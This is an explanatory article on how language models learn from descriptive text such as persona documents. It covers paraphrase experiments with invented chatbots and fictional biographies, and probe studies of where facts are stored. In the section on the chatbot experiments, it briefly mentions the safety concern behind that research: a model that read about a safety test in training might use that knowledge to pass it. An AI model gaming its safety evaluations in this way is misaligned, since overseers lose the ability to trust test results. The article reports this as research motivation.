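# Why language models need many varied restatements to learn from descriptive text

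## How language models learn from descriptions

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, much of which describes things, such as what a country exports, how a drug works, or what a fictional detective is like. Models learn a great deal this way, but they learn less evenly than people do. A model trained on one sentence describing a trait can often recite the sentence but still fail to act on it. Training on many differently worded restatements works better, as does training on documents that explain what the trait implies.

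This matters a good deal when the description is of the model itself. Companies that build AI assistants write persona documents, such as constitutions or "model specs", to set out the character, values or conduct they want. For example, the persona document for an invented assistant, Wren, might contain the sentence "Wren says so when it is unsure". Wren's developer wants it to admit doubt when a user asks something it can't answer reliably, but so far has only a seven-word sentence for a model to predict.

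### Predicting the next token

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text:

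L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. Suppose the text so far is "Wren says so when it is" and the model gives the next word, "unsure", a probability of 0.02. With natural logarithms, the loss at that position is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.99 it would be 0.01. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its predictions, to lower the loss.

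The formula doesn't measure behaviour. Once the model reliably completes Wren's sentence, the loss on that sentence is close to its minimum, so further training on it changes the model very little, whether or not the model ever admits to doubt in a conversation. A sentence that begins with "Wren" trains the model to predict the trait from the name, but doesn't directly train it to predict the name from the trait.

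Models do nevertheless learn facts that they can use in other wordings. Part of the reason is presumably that, as Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taken out of context*, the same fact would appear many times in different phrasings in real pretraining data. A lone sentence in a persona document gives the model only one phrasing.

### Pretraining, midtraining and finetuning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge, general collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has no settled role as an assistant. Finetuning is later training on a smaller, more specific dataset. To make an assistant, developers usually start with supervised finetuning on example conversations, then use methods such as reinforcement learning that favour better replies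 over worse ones. These last steps are together called post-training.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so the amount of training data in each stage is public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtrained on 100 billion, then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to handle longer texts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the family's post-training, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure.

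Midtraining is, broadly, a stage between general pretraining and the training that makes a model an assistant. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats hearsay that it came from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024. The size of the stage varies widely between models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts everything between pretraining and post-training as midtraining. By that definition, the smaller Olmo 3 model's midtraining is about 2.5 per cent the size of its pretraining, while the figure for SmolLM3, another open model, is 40 per cent (3.2 trillion tokens against 8 trillion).

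For persona documents, a narrower definition of midtraining is more helpful. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a base model on documents that resemble pretraining text, discuss the wanted rules or motives, and do not use a user-and-assistant chat format. A related term, synthetic document finetuning, means further training on many model-written documents, all written as if a chosen claim were true. The two overlap heavily. For example, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) apply synthetic document finetuning to a base model before any chat training, which would also count as midtraining.

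### Descriptions and demonstrations

A description is text that states what someone or something is like or does, such as Wren's sentence. A demonstration is a training example that shows the behaviour itself, usually as a prompt and a reply. For example, a user asks when a village chapel got its bell, and the reply offers the 1840s but admits that this is a guess. Training on that example gives the model direct practice in producing such replies, because the loss covers the words of the reply, whereas training on a description only gives it practice in producing the description.

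*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes finetuning on demonstrations as the standard approach but argues that demonstrations leave too much open. The paper gives the example of transcripts in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. This preference could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no wider value. The same problem arises with Wren, since a hundred transcripts in which it admits doubt about old dates are compatible with a habit of hedging about dates, about history, or about everything. A one-sentence description can specify which habit the developer meant, provided the model makes use of it.

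Descriptions and demonstrations differ in content, and format is a poor guide to which one a text contains. If a user asks Wren what it does when it is unsure and Wren replies "I say so", the transcript looks like a demonstration but mostly carries a description. Kutasov and colleagues built transcripts of roughly this sort by converting documents into questions and answers. A short story in which an assistant admits it doesn't know something demonstrates the behaviour without any chat format. Anyone who wants to know what descriptions can do by themselves has to keep demonstrations out of the training text. Berglund and colleagues, who trained models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, checked their reworded descriptions by hand to make sure that none included an example of a chatbot's task.

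### In the prompt or in the weights

A language model answers questions using information from its prompt or its weights. If Wren's sentence is in the prompt, the model can refer back to the exact words at every step of its reply. If the sentence was only in the training data, the model can't refer back to it, because training on the sentence only changed the weights slightly.

Researchers call the first kind of use in-context learning. The second is out-of-context reasoning, the use of information learned in training that does not appear in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the conclusion must require non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the context. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers correctly without writing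 out any steps must have combined two facts it learned in training.

The same reply can have several causes. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that answers in German. If Wren tells a user that it isn't sure about the chapel bell, the prompt may have contained an instruction to flag doubt, or Wren may have memorized that exact question and reply from its training data. A developer has to rule out both before the reply counts as some evidence that the description changed Wren's behaviour.

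Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods using the same material. They invented facts, mostly about nonsense words so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining, and either finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or placed the training documents in its prompt. The model generally made better use of the documents when they were in its prompt, although the advantage almost vanished on the hardest questions, which were about categories with only one fact in the training text. A model that fails to use a statement after finetuning on it may therefore still have the reasoning ability to use that statement when it appears in the prompt.

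A developer could respond by pasting the persona document into every prompt, which would work up to a point. But the document would take up space and computation in each request, and Lampinen and colleagues saw interference as their prompts grew longer. Partly for that reason, they used only one document in eight from their largest datasets. A developer would also presumably want the assistant to keep its character when the document isn't in the prompt.

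### Four tests of one sentence

Suppose the developer has trained a model on Wren's sentence. Whether the model has "learned" it depends on the test. Four tests, ordered from easiest to hardest, cover most of what people mean by "learned".

1. The model recites the sentence. Given "Wren says so when it is", it continues with "unsure". Training practised exactly this.
2. It answers a reworded question, such as "What does Wren do if it doesn't know the answer?" This is knowledge extraction: answering a question about a fact in a form other than the one in which the model trained on it.
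3. It draws a consequence. Wren gave a user a date with no warning attached; was it confident of the date? The sentence mentions neither dates nor missing warnings, but it implies that Wren probably was.
4. It behaves accordingly when nothing in the prompt mentions the trait. A user asks the model, running as Wren, about the chapel bell. The model has no reliable answer, and its reply admits as much.

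The first three tests are about Wren in the third person, so any model with the relevant knowledge could pass them, including a rival company's. The fourth requires the model to apply the description to its own replies. Berglund and colleagues borrow an analogy for this from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he does nothing until he realizes that he might be Brad Pitt. A prompt that names Wren makes the connection easier. Without the name, the model must also have learned that it is Wren.

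Experiments give some support for the ordering. Lampinen and colleagues arranged their own tests in rough order of difficulty, from rephrased facts through reversed ones to chains of deduction, but all of these are questions about facts, so none is equivalent to the fourth test. Berglund and colleagues tested behaviour and found that models recalled descriptions more easily than they acted on them. The order holds for models that learn from descriptions. A model trained only on demonstrations might pass the fourth test and fail the first, because the sentence was not in its training data.

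The fourth test is the easiest to misread. Many models sometimes admit doubt without any training on Wren, so a pass means little until the developer has tried the same questions on a copy without that training. A failure is ambiguous too, because the model may be unable to tell when it is likely to be wrong, in which case no sentence about candour will help. The developer can easily check by putting the sentence in the prompt. If the model still doesn't admit doubt, the problem isn't how it learned the description. Berglund and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that smaller models were worse at the chatbots' tasks even with the descriptions in the prompt.

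### Ways of restating it

A developer who wants more than one sentence about Wren's candour can produce more text in quite different ways.

| Kind of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | Wren says so when it is unsure. (The same sentence again, unchanged.) |
| Paraphrase | If Wren isn't certain of something, it tells you. |
| Change of word order | The assistant that says so when it is unsure is Wren. |
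| New kind of document | From a library's staff newsletter: "The enquiry desk started using Wren in March. It says so when it is unsure, which has spared us several pointless trips to the archive." |
| Spelled-out implication | Wren says so when it is unsure, so if it gives a date without any warning, it was probably fairly confident of that date. |

Each row is one exposure, meaning one occurrence of the fact in training, whether word for word or restated, so an experimenter can hold the number of exposures fixed and vary only the form. A strict paraphrase keeps the content of the original and adds nothing. The newsletter adds a setting, a purpose and some unrelated facts. A collection with many such differences between its documents has document variety. The last row is an example of implication augmentation, which adds text stating what follows from the original statement.

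Published experiments are less clear-cut than the table. Berglund and colleagues had ChatGPT reword their descriptions, so that "The Pangolin AI replies in German" became "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and some of the rewordings added information. Lampinen and colleagues used a single prompt to generate both rephrasings and reversals of each sentence. An improvement credited to "paraphrasing" may therefore come from changed word order or added content, so it is worth checking what the paraphrases contained.

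### Why developers care

Persona documents are descriptions, but users see only the model's replies. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's persona document for its Claude models, includes the hope that Claude will be settled enough in itself to "express uncertainty", which is nearly the same as Wren's sentence. Anthropic calls the document a detailed description of its intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and concedes that the behaviour might not always match.

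Claude's constitution is about eighty pages long. At a generous thousand tokens a page, that is 80,000 tokens, or about one for every 74 million in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Developers don't rely on one pass over so little text. Anthropic has Claude write training data from the constitution: material that helps the model learn the document, conversations to which it is relevant, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible replies. Li and colleagues train models first on varied documents about a spec and then on demonstrations. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* follows the same order with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

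A model may pass the first test but fail the fourth. Kutasov and colleagues call this a key risk of their own method, since a model might recite the constitution perfectly but not respond in accordance with it. Their evidence suggests that Claude models went somewhat beyond recitation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. On realistic chat and agent evaluations, its model scored about the same after training on documents about well-behaved AI as after training on documents about badly behaved AI. The reason is hard to find by studying real assistants, because developers usually train them on documents, demonstrations and rewards together. Made-up chatbots, each described as having a single habit, are much easier to analyze.

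## A test of one repeated sentence against 300 rewordings

Berglund and colleagues invented seven such chatbots, gave each an animal's name and one task, and trained language models on descriptions of them. They were mainly interested in safety testing. A model that had read about a safety test during training might use that knowledge to pass it, so they wanted to know whether a model can act on a description without having seen an example of the behaviour. The claim that models need to see a description in many wordings comes largely from their results.

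### How the test worked

The main model was the largest GPT-3 base model, with 175 billion weights. The team finetuned it on the descriptions, then gave it 100 questions for each chatbot. A typical test prompt gives a question such as "What's the weather like?" as input to Pangolin and ends with "Pangolin:" so that the model writes the reply. The prompt doesn't mention German. This resembles the hardest Wren test, in which the model has to behave as described, except that here the prompt supplies the name.

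Each reply counted as right or wrong, and the overall score was the average across the seven chatbots. Simple programs did most of the marking. A language detector checked Pangolin's replies for German, and for Aardvark, which gives a country's international calling code, a script looked for the correct number anywhere in the reply. Albatross, whose task is to answer incorrectly, was harder to mark, so the team used ChatGPT. A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model failed to learn the description. For example, a model that hasn't learned Zimbabwe's calling code will fail that question even if it has learned Aardvark's task.

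### Copies and rewordings

The first version of the experiment used one sentence per chatbot. The team trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each sentence, with up to five passes through the full set, or 1,500 exposures per sentence. The best score was 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before training, and the team attributes the difference to noise in the marking of one task. Extra repetition didn't help, since one pass gave a better score than five.

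The team then replaced the copies with 300 different wordings of each description. They wrote five versions by hand, asked ChatGPT for thirty more at a time in varied phrasing and style, and threw out any that lacked a required phrase such as "German". They trained the model on this set only once, so it had no more exposures than before, and it scored 17 per cent.

They also tried adding auxiliary demonstrations, which are worked examples for chatbots outside the test. Three extra chatbots each got 300 descriptions and 50 demonstrations, while the seven test chatbots still had only descriptions. In one demonstration, a user asks a chatbot called Oryx how it is. Oryx first writes out the thought that it is Oryx and so must respond in French, then replies "Bien". They hoped the model would learn from Oryx that descriptions predict behaviour and apply this to Pangolin.

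GPT-3's average scores on the seven test chatbots were as follows.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| No training on the chatbots | 2% |
| 300 identical copies of each description | 6% at most |
| Identical copies, plus demonstrations | about 0% |
| 300 rewordings of each description | 17% |
| 300 rewordings, plus demonstrations | 37% |

Demonstrations roughly doubled the score of a model trained on rewordings but didn't improve the score of a model trained on identical copies. Identical copies may leave the model with a memorized string and very little usable knowledge about Pangolin, in which case learning to act on descriptions wouldn't help, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

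In another set of runs, the team kept the amount of training text fixed and varied how much of it consisted of rewordings. With 10 per cent rewordings, the trained model beat the untrained model by a significant margin. That is about thirty wordings per chatbot, if the team spread them evenly. These runs also included the demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how well thirty rewordings of a persona document's sentence would work alone.

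The score fell only modestly when the team mixed the descriptions with ordinary web text, even when web text made up 80 per cent of the total. That is somewhat reassuring for developers, but a persona document would make up far less than a fifth of the text in pretraining.

### Scores for each chatbot

The average conceals very large differences between tasks. These are GPT-3's scores after training on rewordings and demonstrations together.

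| Chatbot | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka is a weak test of whether a model can act on a description, because its description contains the whole reply. A model could pass by associating the name with a phrase. Quokka makes up a seventh of the average, so a model that had learned only that phrase would score about 14 per cent overall. Quokka could therefore account for most of the 17 per cent scored with rewordings and no demonstrations. The breakdown above doesn't settle how much it contributed, because it comes from runs with demonstrations.

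Still, rewording seems to have worked better than identical copies even if the model was only repeating the phrase. The 300 identical copies of Quokka's description also contained the phrase, yet an average of 6 per cent means that the model produced it on fewer than half of Quokka's questions.

The zero for Pangolin is surprising, because Pangolin is the usual illustration of the study. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarizes the finding as a model replying in German after training on a description of a German-speaking chatbot. In the main set-up, none of the four GPT-3 models did this, and the best result was 9 per cent, from Meta's small LLaMA-7B model. The French demonstrations may have interfered. The marking instructions for Albatross include a rule for replies in French, which suggests that some replies were wrongly in French.

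Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the test prompt. With the same training, GPT-3's average score ranged from 5 to 42 per cent across seven prompt formats. The best was the format used in the demonstrations, which prompts the model to write out its chatbot's task before replying. Adding a worked example, meant as a hint, made the scores much worse. In the main format, the team checked ten replies per task and found none in which the model recited the description first.

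### Combining two documents

Users don't always address an assistant by name, so the team also tested whether a model could identify a chatbot from an alias. Each chatbot had two, such as "Latent's AI assistant" or the assistant with a 64k context window. Some training documents linked an alias to Pangolin and others linked Pangolin to German, but none linked the alias to German. To reply correctly, the model had to combine the two facts without writing out any steps.

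The best average was 9 per cent, from LLaMA-13B. Scores on nearly all the tasks were close to zero. The exception was the task of answering in German, which GPT-3 models did on most of the questions with one prompt format, although the prompt contained neither "Pangolin" nor "German". Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this. However, a model that answered in German under any alias would get the same score, so the result depends on the evidence that the other chatbots' aliases didn't also produce German.

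Given this result, Wren's developer can't count on the model to connect documents that describe Wren with separate documents that say Wren is the library's enquiry assistant. It would be safer to put the description and the role in the same documents.

### Recalling a description and acting on it

The team measured recall separately, using 50 prompts that the models had not seen in training. A program checked whether each answer contained the right keywords. With enough training text, even the smallest models scored close to the maximum. The models improved much less at acting on the descriptions. The smallest GPT-3 model averaged 10 per cent on that task, almost all of it from Quokka's phrase. This appears to be the first measurement of the gap between how well a model can report a description and how well it can follow one.

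Some of the gap is simply a lack of skill, since the smaller models did worse at the tasks even with the descriptions in the prompt. But every model did better that way than after training on the descriptions, so lack of skill can't account for all the failures. The models could do more of the tasks than they did. (Larger models also did better at acting on descriptions they had learned in training.)

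Recall didn't depend on rewordings the way action did. In a separate experiment without paraphrases, the team described 60 chatbots using two invented news sources that contradicted each other. For 40 of them, further text agreed with one source or the other. The team asked GPT-3 what the remaining 20 chatbots did. When one source had been right at least nine times in ten, the model gave that source's version 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The team also tried to get models to act on the more reliable source's descriptions, but the early results were inconclusive.

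### A description that later training amplifies

A description may matter even if it has little visible effect at first. The team trained LLaMA-7B on the reworded descriptions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward for a reply y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × is_german(y)

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more positive reviews, and is_german(y) is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German, so a model was unlikely to find the larger reward by accident. A control model had the same training without Pangolin's descriptions.

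The control model learned to write glowing reviews in English, never found the German bonus, and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95. The model trained on descriptions of Pangolin was replying in German 88 per cent of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. Presumably the descriptions made German replies just common enough for reinforcement learning to find and reinforce them. Developers usually follow training on a persona document with reinforcement learning, so a description that scores badly in the tests above might still change how the finished assistant behaves if the later rewards happen to favour the described behaviour.

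### Was rewording necessary and sufficient?

Berglund and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing was "necessary and sufficient" for out-of-context reasoning in their set-up, but both parts of that claim are weaker than they sound.

"Sufficient" means that the model did better than one with no training on the chatbots, but it still got five out of six questions wrong. The description also only had to call up a skill GPT-3 already had, such as writing German or naming opposites. The team notes that unfamiliar tasks would be a tougher test.

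The claim that varied rewordings are necessary rests on the failure of two alternatives: more copies of the same sentence and added demonstrations. The team did not try others, such as a single long document about each chatbot. They also reused training settings from an earlier, simpler version of the task without tuning them for this one. Different settings might have made the identical copies more effective, although nothing in the results suggests a large difference.

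The bigger problem is that "paraphrasing" combined several changes, since ChatGPT's rewordings also changed the word order and sometimes added information. Word order could matter because the team noticed, during the same project, that models trained on a fact in one direction often can't produce it in the other. But it probably doesn't explain why training on copies of one sentence failed, because a sentence such as "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions" already puts the name before the trait, as the test prompt requires. The team left open why paraphrasing helps and which kinds help most.

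### What newer models have shown

GPT-3 is very old by the field's standards. Evans, who led the 2023 project, now describes papers from that year as studies of weaker models that are still worth reading for their experimental designs. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reused the design with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, training both on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, without any demonstrations. The chatbots were Pangolin, from the 2023 project; a version of that project's Albatross that gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions; and a new one, Axolotl, that uses words that begin with vowels.

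They also tested the opposite direction, from behaviour to name. They showed the model some of a chatbot's typical replies as if the model had written them, then asked for its name and how it behaves. After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when it had seen none. Even this much stronger model failed to identify Albatross or Axolotl, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

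In the other test, Imran and colleagues trained models on seven successive batches of replies in which more and more of the words began with vowels. A GPT-4o that had already trained on the descriptions began 50 per cent of its words with vowels after four batches, while an ordinary GPT-4o needed all seven to reach that level. For GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference. The GPT-4o result fits the earlier finding that a description can speed up later training, but the control is weaker because the ordinary GPT-4o had not trained on any chatbot descriptions. The control in the film-review experiment had trained on descriptions of nine other chatbots and lacked only Pangolin's. GPT-4o's tendency to call itself Axolotl also began to fall after the second batch, before it began to use more of these words than the ordinary model. This does not fit well with the idea that it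 was using the description to work out what behaviour the training was meant to produce.

Imran and colleagues did not train either model on 300 identical copies, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-4o needs rewordings as GPT-3 did. The only direct comparison of copies and rewordings of these descriptions still seems to be the one done with GPT-3.

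## How varied wording changes where a fact is stored

Experiments with simpler facts suggest why rewording helps. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, trained small models on their biographies, and then asked the models questions about these people. They varied the wording and the order of the sentences separately, whereas ChatGPT's rewordings of the chatbot descriptions often changed both at once. They also examined the models' internal states to see how early in a biography each fact became available.

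### The biographies

Each invented person has a unique full name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. A program chooses the first five at random and independently of one another, so knowing a person's university does not help predict their employer. The city of work is always the location of the employer's headquarters.

The program then writes a biography of six sentences, one for each attribute, in the order above. It picks each sentence from about fifty templates. One biography opens with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The other sentences use "she" and give Princeton as her home town, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as her university, communications as her subject, Meta Platforms as her employer and Menlo Park as her place of work.

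Allen-Zhu and Li trained their main model from scratch on biographies alone, with about 540 passes through the full set. The model had 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. By the end of training, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. They then finetuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half, counting only exact answers as correct.

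The training data therefore included a biography of everyone in the test but no questions about them. Memorizing the text is enough to recite Anya's biography. Answering a question about her employer requires knowledge extraction, because the question doesn't repeat the words that came before "Meta Platforms" in training.

### Changing the words and changing the order

With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were dates of birth, which directly follow the name in the biography, and it got 33 per cent of those questions right. It answered the finetuning questions almost perfectly, so it had at least memorized those answers, but this didn't help it answer questions about other people.

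Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies in three ways, which they call knowledge augmentation. Multiplicity gives each person several biographies written from different templates. Permutation shuffles the six sentences in each biography. Full-name augmentation replaces pronouns with the person's full name, so "she" becomes "Anya Briar Forger".

| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
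|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

All the models got the same amount of training. A model with five biographies of Anya saw each about 108 times, instead of one 540 times, so extra exposures can't explain the improvement.

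Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. Five orders of the same six sentences gave a score of 70 per cent, while five wordings in a fixed order gave only 41 per cent. Shuffling lowered the score when each person had only one biography, probably because the date of birth no longer came straight after the name.

More repetition and a larger model didn't help either. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 682 million weights, almost 7,000 for every person, on 1,350 passes through a set with one biography per person, and it still failed on the test questions, whatever finetuning settings they tried. They considered whether finetuning had made the model forget the biographies, but a lighter method that leaves the original weights almost intact did only slightly better. They later found similar results with a billion weights and 20 million people. However, a model trained on single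 biographies and questions together scored 86.6 per cent, so varied text isn't the only remedy.

### Finding the employer inside the model

As a language model reads a text, it computes a list of numbers at each token, called its internal state. In the 124-million-weight model, this list has 768 numbers. The state can reflect the current token and everything before it, but nothing after it. If the state after "Anya Briar Forger was born on" contains information about Meta Platforms, the model has connected Anya with her employer four sentences before the biography mentions the company.

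Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this information with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an attribute from the model's internal state. Here, the probes predicted the first token of the employer's name. Allen-Zhu and Li placed probes just before each of the six attributes and trained them on only half of the people. They kept the language model's weights fixed, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer.

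For a model trained on one biography per person, a probe for Anya's employer would work like this:

1. The model reads "Anya Briar Forger was born on". The probe is right about 1 per cent of the time, which is no better than always guessing the most common answer.
2. The model reads on through her date of birth, home town, university and subject. The probe's accuracy stays at around 2 per cent or less.
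3. The model reads "She had a professional role at", the words just before the employer. The probe's accuracy jumps to almost 100 per cent.

The model had learned to predict the employer at that point in the biography, but it hadn't connected the employer with Anya's name. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it may rely on a "flawed logic", in which someone born on that date who went to that university must work for Meta. This works in training because the same details always come before the employer, and together they identify Anya about as reliably as her name does. The loss therefore doesn't push the model to use her name instead.

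That shortcut is much less useful when the biographies vary. The employer may come last in one version of Anya's biography and first in another, before any mention of her birth or education, so her name is the only clue that is always there. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe could identify the employer 99.9 per cent of the time at the first position.

| Biographies for each person | Probe finds the employer at the first position |
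|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 1% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 21% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 6% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 97% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 99.9% |

Attribute order would account for about 17 of the 21 percentage points. In one shuffled biography out of six, the employer is the first attribute, so the model is just about to state it.

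Rewording did little for the employer when the order stayed fixed, with accuracy at only 6 per cent. It did more for attributes nearer the name, raising accuracy for the city of birth from 6 to 45 per cent. Repeating the full name helped even without any other variation. When every sentence in a single biography began with the person's full name, such as "Anya Briar Forger", the probe found the employer at the first position 53 per cent of the time.

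### Why a later question can retrieve the fact

A question about Anya's employer contains her name but not her date of birth, home town or university. A model trained on one fixed biography per person needs those details to produce "Meta Platforms", so it can't answer from the question alone. After training on varied biographies, the model's internal state already contains her employer once it has read her name. Finetuning then only has to teach the model which attribute each question is about. The model handles everyone's attributes in the same way, so finetuning on questions about half of the people also lets it answer questions about the other half.

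Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with another probe, which read the model's internal state when the input was only a person's name. Across the different sets of biographies, this probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. This correlation is not conclusive, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, but it makes poor finetuning an unlikely explanation for the failures.

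A further experiment shows that a model can easily attach a fact to other details in the text instead of to the person. Allen-Zhu and Li grouped the six sentences into three pairs and shuffled the pairs, but kept the order within each pair fixed, so that the date of birth always came before the city of birth. The probe identified the city much more accurately once the model had read the date. Additional versions of each biography reduced this dependence but didn't remove it. Similarly, models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides tend to link a city such as Bellevue with the neighbouring "WA" instead of with the person.

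### Varied text about other people

Not every fact needs its own set of rewordings. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000, the "minority", still had one shuffled biography each. They trained a model on both groups, finetuned it only on questions about celebrities, and tested it on the minority. Accuracy rose from 4.4 per cent without the celebrities to 86.8 per cent with them.

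The probes showed that the model now also linked the minority's attributes more directly to their names. It had apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies a general way of storing biographical facts and used it for everyone. Allen-Zhu and Li also found a large effect with more natural biographies written by Meta's LLaMA model, where accuracy for the minority rose from 10 to 76.3 per cent.

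This benefit has limits. The minority had a lot of help, because five-sixths of the biographies in the combined collection were of celebrities. The benefit was also smaller when the two groups' biographies were written differently, either because the minority's sentences had a fixed order and the celebrities' did not, or because only the minority's biographies repeated the full name. Adding Wikipedia and books instead of celebrities improved the model's English, but it still answered questions about the minority poorly. A developer therefore can't assume that adding just any varied text will make a single description of Wren usable.

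### Do other models store facts this way?

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, repeated the basic comparison with 120,000 invented people and two newer model designs, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They asked the models to complete sentences from biographies with unfamiliar wording. The models gave exactly the right attribute about 3 per cent of the time when trained on one biography per person, and 81 and 83 per cent of the time when trained on five. Scores were nearly as high when the number of biographies per person varied randomly around an average of five.

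They also offer a mathematical explanation based on a simplified model with one layer. Attention is the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. Let zₛ be the attention on token s, and let yₒ,ₛ be how strongly that token supports answer o. Leaving out constants for the learning rates, Wang and colleagues show that

zₛ² − Σₒ yₒ,ₛ²

stays the same throughout training. A token therefore gains attention as its influence on the answers grows. Their interpretation is that a template phrase such as "her major was" gets little attention if many different answers follow it, because it says little about which one is correct. Varied biographies put each phrase before more people's answers, so the name becomes the better clue.

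As this predicts, both larger models attended more to names after training on five biographies per person. This evidence is fairly rough, because Wang and colleagues averaged attention across layers, and the amount of attention on a token doesn't show how the model uses that token.

These models are all small and were trained from scratch on text about invented people. *How do language models learn facts?*, a 2025 study that also uses the biographies, cites earlier evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large language models do. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes how pretrained models load facts about a person or place onto the last token of its name, but by several overlapping routes through the network. "Stored at the name" is therefore shorthand for saying that the fact is in the weights and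 the model retrieves it when it processes the name.

A person's name alone may not be enough to recover a fact about them. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) finetuned three pretrained models with roughly 3 to 4 billion weights on biographies of 10,000 invented people. They used probes on shortened versions of the biographies to compare models that could answer questions about these facts with models that could only recite them. Probes did much better with the name and the words that introduce the attribute, as in "Meghan Charles was involved in work as", than with just the name.

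For people's jobs, that short phrase gave 82 per cent of the accuracy that the full preceding text gave in the Llama model that was good at recall, compared with 48 per cent in the model that was poor at it. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation of retrieval, because a question normally includes both a name and the kind of fact it asks for. But Zhang and colleagues changed when the models saw questions in training, not how varied the biographies were, so their results can't confirm that varied wording moves a fact to the name.

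### Does varied wording still help after pretraining?

Pretrained models already know a lot about names, companies and questions, so they might need less variety. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion weights. One of their invented facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. They trained the models either on the same statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

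Each answer then received a lenient mark for stating the relevant fact and a strict mark for answering the actual question, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. The gap between the two marks was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements, but only 3 or 4 with varied examples. In a separate comparison, even 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or a paraphrase of it, with no worked consequences, reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

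A model trained on twenty facts in succession also retained sentences it could no longer use to answer questions. In 54 cases, the model learned a fact from repeated statements and later failed every question about it. The original sentence still typically kept 69 per cent of the increase in log-probability it had gained from training.

Varied text about other facts also mattered. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact followed by ten others, then tested it on the first. Accuracy was about 8 per cent when the later facts came as repeated statements, compared with 46 per cent when they came as varied examples. Teaching the first fact with varied examples made no clear difference. This resembles the celebrity effect, but the cause may be different, because training on repeated statements may do more damage to what the model already knows.

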